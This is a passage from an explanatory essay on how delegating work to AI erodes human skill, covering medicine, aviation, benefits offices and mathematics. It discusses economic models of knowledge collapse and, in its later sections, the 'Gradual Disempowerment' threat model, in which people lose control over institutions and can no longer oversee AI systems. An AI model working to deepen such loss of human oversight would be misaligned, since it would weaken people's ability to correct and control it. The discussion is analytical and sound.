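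Suppose also that practice prevents a six-percentage-point fall in unassisted detection, the size of the drop in Poland. If the AI is unavailable for ten in every 1,000 examinations, the practice helps fewer than one extra patient per 1,000 on average. Under these assumptions, the clinic should require the practice only if the AI is unavailable for more than a tenth of examinations.

The answer changes if practice also makes doctors better when the AI is on. If it raises detection by one percentage point in the other 900 examinations, they find an adenoma in nine more patients, which outweighs the eight. The case for practice at this clinic therefore depends less on outages than on whether practice helps doctors work better with AI, which the colonoscopy studies don't settle. The Norwegian trial found no significant loss of unassisted skill, so there may also be no loss for practice to prevent.

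Even if practice without AI helps more patients than it harms, the patient whose adenoma the doctor misses may get nothing in return. Hospitals already accept a similar trade-off when trainees operate on patients, but a supervisor can step in if something goes wrong. A clinic that withholds AI so doctors can practise should at least tell patients and let them refuse. It should also avoid practising mainly on the patients least likely to object.

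People can often practise first and use the system afterwards. A caseworker could decide a claim alone, then compare her decision with the software's before notifying the family. The family would wait a little longer but still benefit from the software. Based on Heydari's model, trying each case first may also teach her more about the software's mistakes. A doctor could examine part of the bowel alone and then again with AI, though the procedure would take longer. A pilot who lands by hand can't repeat the landing with the autopilot, but the other pilot can take over if needed.

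Another way to limit the harm is to practise when mistakes matter least. The FAA suggests that captains consider weather and traffic when deciding whether to practise. If the conditions are too strict, pilots get little or no practice. One airline told its pilots to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments, but its managers admitted to the Inspector General's auditors that the airline rarely, if ever, flew in such environments. Practice in fine weather may also leave a pilot unprepared for an instrument failure in a storm.

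### When a simulator is enough

A simulator removes the dilemma if it exercises the same skill as the real job. Closed claims do this fairly well for the benefits office, because they contain the documents a caseworker would normally see. They don't let her practise questioning a claimant, though, and there are no closed claims under a law that has just taken effect. Recorded colonoscopies could help doctors practise spotting growths, but not steering the camera to expose them.

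Pilots can sensibly practise some emergencies, such as losing all engines, only in a simulator. It is harder for simulator practice to replace ordinary hand flying. Sunjoo Advani, whose company surveyed the airlines, argues that simulators are forgiving and lack real weather, live traffic, fatigue and true surprise. Advani thinks pilots also need practice on real flights to build confidence.

A short refresher may be enough if the skill returns quickly and people have warning. RASG-PA quotes a master's thesis by Puentes reporting that, after a break, as little as five minutes' practice restored flying skill to as much as 75 per cent of proficiency. A pilot coming back from leave could easily practise for five minutes in a simulator, but one whose autopilot disconnects during an approach could not. If a skill takes as long to rebuild as the accountants' did, either people need to practise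 it regularly or there must be a reserve of people who still have it.

### Why a firm may spend too little

Suppose several private firms compete to process benefit claims for local governments. One firm spends £100,000 a year on practice that maintains its staff's skills. The practice saves the firm £60,000 in expected losses and is worth another £90,000 to others, including families who avoid wrong decisions and rival firms that later hire its staff. The total benefit of £150,000 exceeds the cost, but the firm itself loses £40,000, and competitors that skip the practice can charge less.

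Workers could pay for the practice by accepting lower wages, since the skill might help them get another job. But they have little reason to do so if future employers can't recognise the skill or don't expect to need it. The firm would pay for more practice if it had to compensate everyone harmed by its mistakes, although in Gan and Gan's model it might still keep only a small reserve of skill.

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) see no apparent economic reason for AI developers to address over-reliance, especially if that means encouraging people to use their products less. They searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found none on deskilling. They call for regulation and public information campaigns. Developers do have some reason to help when customers want to learn, and Maier and colleagues note that ChatGPT, Gemini and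 Claude all offer learning modes that emphasise guiding questions. A firm trying to clear a backlog of claims is less likely to want a learning mode.

### What a regulator could require

If a regulator requires every competing firm to maintain the skill, none can gain an advantage by neglecting it. The regulator could set a minimum number of hours of unassisted work, and compliance would be easy to check. But researchers don't know how many hours a caseworker needs to maintain the skill, and the FAA's objection to quotas also applies.

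Requiring a minimum level of performance seems better. The regulator could test a random sample of each firm's staff on unfamiliar cases, with the system off, and require them to catch a certain share of the errors. Each firm could then choose the cheapest mix of practice, simulation and reserved work that met the standard. Small firms could pay into a shared unit that keeps experts in practice and lends them out during failures.

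The regulator would have to vary the test so that firms couldn't coach people to pass it, and should exempt tasks where losing the skill does no harm. It would also need inspectors who could judge the results. When the Inspector General audited the FAA, the agency had given its inspectors no guidance on judging whether pilots had enough opportunities to practise flying by hand.

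## What happens if a whole society delegates for generations?

If every benefits office had delegated the same work for sixty years, an office that needed the skill again could not hire or borrow anyone who had it. Each generation would have only the knowledge that the previous one had kept up and passed on.

### A model of knowledge collapse

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a community whose members need two kinds of knowledge to make good decisions. General knowledge, such as how a disease works, is useful to everyone in a field. Context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms, concerns a single case. The two are complements, meaning each makes the other more valuable. In the model, context-specific knowledge is worth nothing without general knowledge, because a doctor who has noted every symptom still can't treat a disease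 she doesn't understand.

People gain both kinds of knowledge from the same effort. A doctor who puzzles over a difficult case learns about her patient and also a little about the disease, which other doctors can use. She does it for her patient. Her contribution to medicine helps many others but makes almost no difference to her, so she ignores it when deciding how much effort to put in. Economists call this uncounted benefit an externality.

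The AI in the model advises on individual cases. It gives the doctor much of the information she used to get by studying, so she studies less. Her decisions improve, but she and her colleagues add less to general knowledge.

They need to keep adding to it because the world changes. New diseases appear, for example, and old treatments stop working. The model measures general knowledge by its precision, X, which is high when the community's shared picture is close to the truth. From one cohort of people to the next, it changes as follows:

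1/X(next) = 1/(X + L) + D

L is what the current cohort's learning adds, and D is how much the world changes. Suppose D is 0.1 and X is 5. The cohort must add 5 to keep X at 5. If nobody learns, X falls to 3.3 after one cohort, 2.5 after two and 0.8 after ten. Over those ten cohorts, the chance that people's general judgment is close enough to be useful falls from 97 to 64 per cent. If a decision succeeds only when both kinds of knowledge are good enough, even perfect advice about every patient can't then raise the success rate above 64 per cent.

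Whether general knowledge disappears depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for learning falls. Suppose this knowledge falls to a hundredth of an already low level. The learning needed to maintain it then falls to about a ten-thousandth, and the reward for learning to about a tenth. If people study 4 per cent less for every 1 per cent cut in the reward, their effort also falls to about a ten-thousandth. A small stock of knowledge keeps shrinking to nothing if people respond more strongly than this, and recovers if they respond less strongly.

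In the strong-response case, the long-run outcome depends on whether the AI's accuracy is above a threshold. Below the threshold, a community that starts with enough general knowledge keeps much of it, while one that starts with too little loses it all. Above the threshold, every community ends up with none. The change is abrupt because the long-run level of knowledge can still be well above zero just below the threshold.

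This condition is demanding because a 10 per cent cut in the reward would have to reduce effort by about a third. Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate how people actually respond. According to *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), the MIT Stone Center's summary of their work, AI erodes general knowledge without eliminating it where learning is less flexible, as in professions with compulsory training.

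Acemoglu and colleagues point to studies that found less activity on Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers answer each other's questions, and on Wikipedia pages about topics that ChatGPT handles well. This fits their theory, but it doesn't show that people know less. Many of the questions people stopped posting may already have had answers.

### Why more accurate advice can do harm

Improvements in the AI's advice have diminishing returns. In the model, raising the precision of a person's knowledge about her own case from 1 to 2 increases her chance of judging it well by 16 percentage points, while raising it from 5 to 6 adds only about one. Meanwhile, each further loss of general knowledge does more damage than the last, because there is less of it left. Welfare therefore rises with the AI's accuracy up to a point and then falls. For some parameter values, any AI advice does harm in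 the long run.

Acemoglu and colleagues propose that a regulator make AI advice less accurate by adding random noise. If general knowledge has fallen too low, the regulator first blocks the advice entirely, so that people have to learn for themselves. Once knowledge has recovered, the regulator allows the advice again but permanently caps its accuracy at the best level.

The cap would be hard to set. In the model, the best accuracy for a very large community that is vulnerable to collapse is more than 80 per cent of the accuracy at which knowledge collapses, so a cap set 25 per cent above the best accuracy would cause the collapse it was meant to prevent.

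The proposal also relies on a steady-state test, in which Acemoglu and colleagues judge a policy by its average results over an unlimited future. Their calculation therefore leaves out any harm done during a temporary ban, however long it lasts, including harm to patients who receive worse treatment. A less painful remedy in the same model is to improve how people share what they learn, which always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely.

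### What if AI discovers things itself?

In the basic model, AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues extend the model so that AI produces some new general knowledge in every period, which they call synthetic data. General knowledge then never falls to zero. More accurate personal advice still lowers the level at which it settles, while more discovery by AI raises it. They expected AI discovery to matter most where a computer can check the results, as with formal proofs.

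AI now makes many discoveries in mathematics. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) says that AI can produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no human help. *Math after AI* (2026) warns that anyone who hopes AI can't pose problems or build theories will be disappointed. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis in about six weeks. The proof also settled the original Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years.

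The basic model therefore doesn't describe mathematics. Its explanation of why knowledge decays doesn't fit well either, because a theorem stays true however much the world changes. The stock of proved theorems is growing quickly and is in no danger of collapse.

The Riemann proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, the proof-checking language, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). Computers had confirmed every line, but mathematicians did not yet understand how the proof works. In the extension with synthetic data, people effortlessly absorb whatever AI discovers, which clearly did not happen here.

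How much this matters depends on what mathematics is for. *Navigating the AI crisis* (Aougab, 2026) describes the view that its main goal is to produce truths, so society should give its resources to whoever or whatever produces the most. Aougab rejects this view because he considers mathematics a human practice by definition. Even if producing truths were the main goal, somebody would still have to check what the formal statements mean. Etingof and Gerovitch want mathematicians to focus on understanding and explaining results, with AI's help, rather than competing to produce them.

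Other fields, where computers can't check the results so easily, are closer to the basic model.

### Who teaches the next generation?

The model also assumes that everyone in a cohort is identical and lives for one period. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that real generations overlap. Anthropologists have argued that humans evolved to live long past childbearing age partly because grandmothers helped to feed and raise the young. Robbins thinks experienced people similarly help preserve knowledge by teaching and correcting others. They do this because they care about their successors or reputations, and AI advice doesn't remove those motives. Adding even a few such people to the model would have the same effect as synthetic data, so general knowledge could no longer fall to zero. Robbins would pay senior practitioners to audit and correct AI output rather than make AI advice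 worse.

The mathematical point is correct, but today's senior doctors, like the first operators of Bainbridge's automated plants, learned their work before the machines arrived. If today's juniors learn much less, fewer people will be able to play the grandmother's part in forty years. Overlapping generations would then delay the loss by about the length of a career.

Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models how novices acquire tacit knowledge. Experts can't fully put this practical skill into words, so novices have to learn it by working alongside them. In his model, people are novices for one period and experts for the next, and each novice becomes exactly as skilled as the expert who trained her.

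Ide shows that automating entry-level work can slow growth even if the number of junior jobs stays the same, because fewer juniors learn from the best people in their field. Suppose the best lawyer in a town employs four juniors, and software lets her manage with two. The other two find jobs with a mediocre lawyer who couldn't previously afford any staff. Nobody is unemployed, and the town's lawyers handle more cases than before. But the next generation has two excellent lawyers instead of four, and they can train fewer people.

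The two displaced juniors would be willing to pay to learn from the best lawyer, since they would earn more later. But they have no savings and can't borrow against a skill they don't have yet. They can offer only their labour, which the software has made less valuable.

Automation can instead make skill spread faster. If the software saves the best lawyer enough time to run three teams of two, she trains six juniors instead of four. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better, but he notes that nobody has yet tracked where the displaced juniors go.

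The best evidence on junior jobs comes from American payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 per cent relative to less exposed work, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The falls were concentrated in occupations where AI replaces labour instead of assisting it. They reported in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that the gap had grown to 19 per cent by August 2026. Other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in the United States and Britain, according to a policy brief from SIEPR at Stanford.

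Total employment in the same payroll records rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent even in the most exposed occupations, according to GPA's *Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment*. Fortune (2026) reported that critics blame the weak market for juniors on high interest rates or on earlier over-hiring by technology companies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for shocks that hit a whole firm, and they got similar results when they excluded technology firms. This makes the critics' explanations less convincing but doesn't rule them out. Payroll records can't show what the juniors who do find jobs are learning.

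### Young mathematicians who expect to leave

People may also stop learning a skill because they expect machines to take it over. In October 2026, three graduate students in MIT's mathematics department published a survey of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. According to DeepTech, they had planned to survey only their own department, but the questionnaire spread to nearly 60 universities. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) gives the main results.

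| Question | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics, over the last couple of months | Fell: about 70% | Rose: 9% |
| Getting a permanent academic job | Harder: 76% | Easier: 7% |
| Motivation to do research | Lower: 77% | Higher: 10% |
| Using AI for research | Dislike it: 55% | Like it: 31% |

Mathematicians who were upset about AI may have been more likely to answer the survey, and people who say they might leave often stay. But the survey came before the Riemann proof, which probably lowered mathematicians' morale.

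Those who stay may learn less. The University of Washington's *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research* describes how doctoral students have traditionally spent years struggling with technical arguments, and so learned to tell promising approaches from misleading ones. A student who asks AI for the proof can skip that struggle. Baker (2026), who already has the training his students might miss, calls AI a fantastic tool for someone at his career stage in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, but urges mathematicians to protect what matters before it is irreversibly destroyed.

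Universities could make that training worthwhile again by changing what they reward. Etingof and Gerovitch propose judging young mathematicians less by their papers and more by talks, discussions and oral examinations, where they must show they understand the subject.

### Losing influence without a single bad decision

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this reluctance to invest in skills that machines may soon replace "anticipatory disinvestment". This idea is a small part of the paper's argument that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI rebelling or any person making an obvious mistake.

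Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. These systems also need people. Firms need workers, and workers have wages to spend. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this need is much of the reason institutions keep serving people, and that we overlook it because we have never lived without it.

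AI could gradually remove the need for human labor through steps that are each sensible. A company replaces some of its staff because its competitors have, a tax office automates because the software makes fewer mistakes, and an army automates because a rival army has. Eventually the government could collect most of its revenue from AI companies and keep order with few police officers. It would then have less reason to care what citizens want, much as governments that depend on oil revenue tend to be less responsive to their people.

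Kulveit and colleagues argue that the different systems can make matters worse instead of keeping each other in check. If people lose their wages and the government supports them instead, they come to depend on the government just as it stops depending on them. Companies that profit from AI can also use their money to influence laws and public opinion.

Most of this loss of influence would happen even if nobody lost any skill. If every caseworker, soldier and accountant stayed as capable as today, but machines did their jobs better for a hundredth of the price, threatening to strike would achieve nothing. Keeping people in practice is therefore not enough to preserve their influence.

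Lost skill matters more when people try to recover their influence. To take a service back from machines, citizens need to understand it well enough to see that something is wrong, and they need somebody who can run it. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who rely on AI to tell them what the law says, and oversight boards that can't follow the systems they oversee. Some of these failures would happen because the laws and systems are too complex for anyone to understand, however well trained. But if people also stopped learning how government works, they would be as poorly equipped to choose their rulers as the voters Tocqueville described.

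Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that Kulveit and colleagues leave out most of what societies do when a technology threatens them. He argues that the feedback loops they describe all make things worse, whereas people notice changes, disagree about what they mean, and organise to resist. He expects conflict, reversals and different outcomes in different countries rather than steady decline.

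Some mathematicians have already begun to resist. *Math after AI* quotes a call for "total opposition to artificial mathematics", which would include academic posts reserved for people who avoid AI. But the survey also shows the kind of pressure that worries Kulveit and colleagues. According to DeepTech, more than half of the young mathematicians who use AI in their research don't like using it, yet more than 60 per cent pay for it themselves, mostly because they fear falling behind.

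Jedlička is right that a smooth decline is unlikely. But Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and argue that it would become harder as AI made surveillance and policing more effective. If so, much of the outcome depends on whether people object while institutions still need them.

Another reply is that people could keep their influence by owning the machines. Kulveit and colleagues counter that England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution rich and powerful but still lost ground to entrepreneurs. They also accept that people might live very comfortably with much less influence. They explain how disempowerment could happen but don't estimate how likely it is.

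### What would make the loss irreversible?

In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, banning AI restores general knowledge only if enough of it is left. Below a certain level, people share so little knowledge that studying an individual case brings them little benefit, so they study too little to stop the decline, even without AI. If people respond less strongly to rewards, any knowledge that survives grows back after a ban. The model leaves out governments that pay people to teach and do research even when those people would otherwise gain little from learning. A society that noticed the decline could therefore reverse it by funding this work, provided it still had people able to do it.

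Tacit knowledge is harder to restore than written knowledge because it passes from person to person. If one generation of surgeons trained nobody, the next would have textbooks and recordings but no one to correct their technique. People first developed surgery without teachers and could do so again, but many patients would die while the new surgeons learned.

AI might preserve some of this knowledge and teach it, as the customer-service tool seems to have passed on the habits of the best agents. That would help a society that chose to stop delegating, but not one that had to relearn the work because the AI had failed or become untrustworthy.

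A society could also come to depend on more work than its people can do without AI. If AI let hospitals treat ten times as many patients, doctors as skilled as today's could take over only a tenth of the work. Going back would leave the other patients untreated, and few governments would choose that unless the system had already failed badly.

Finally, people have to want to take the work back. Someone who has never seen a caseworker decide a claim may not consider it a loss when that skill disappears, and nobody may be left to tell her what it was like. If a skill takes a career to master, a society might have to keep some people in training for decades before anyone needs them to answer Mulgan's question about the next generation early enough.
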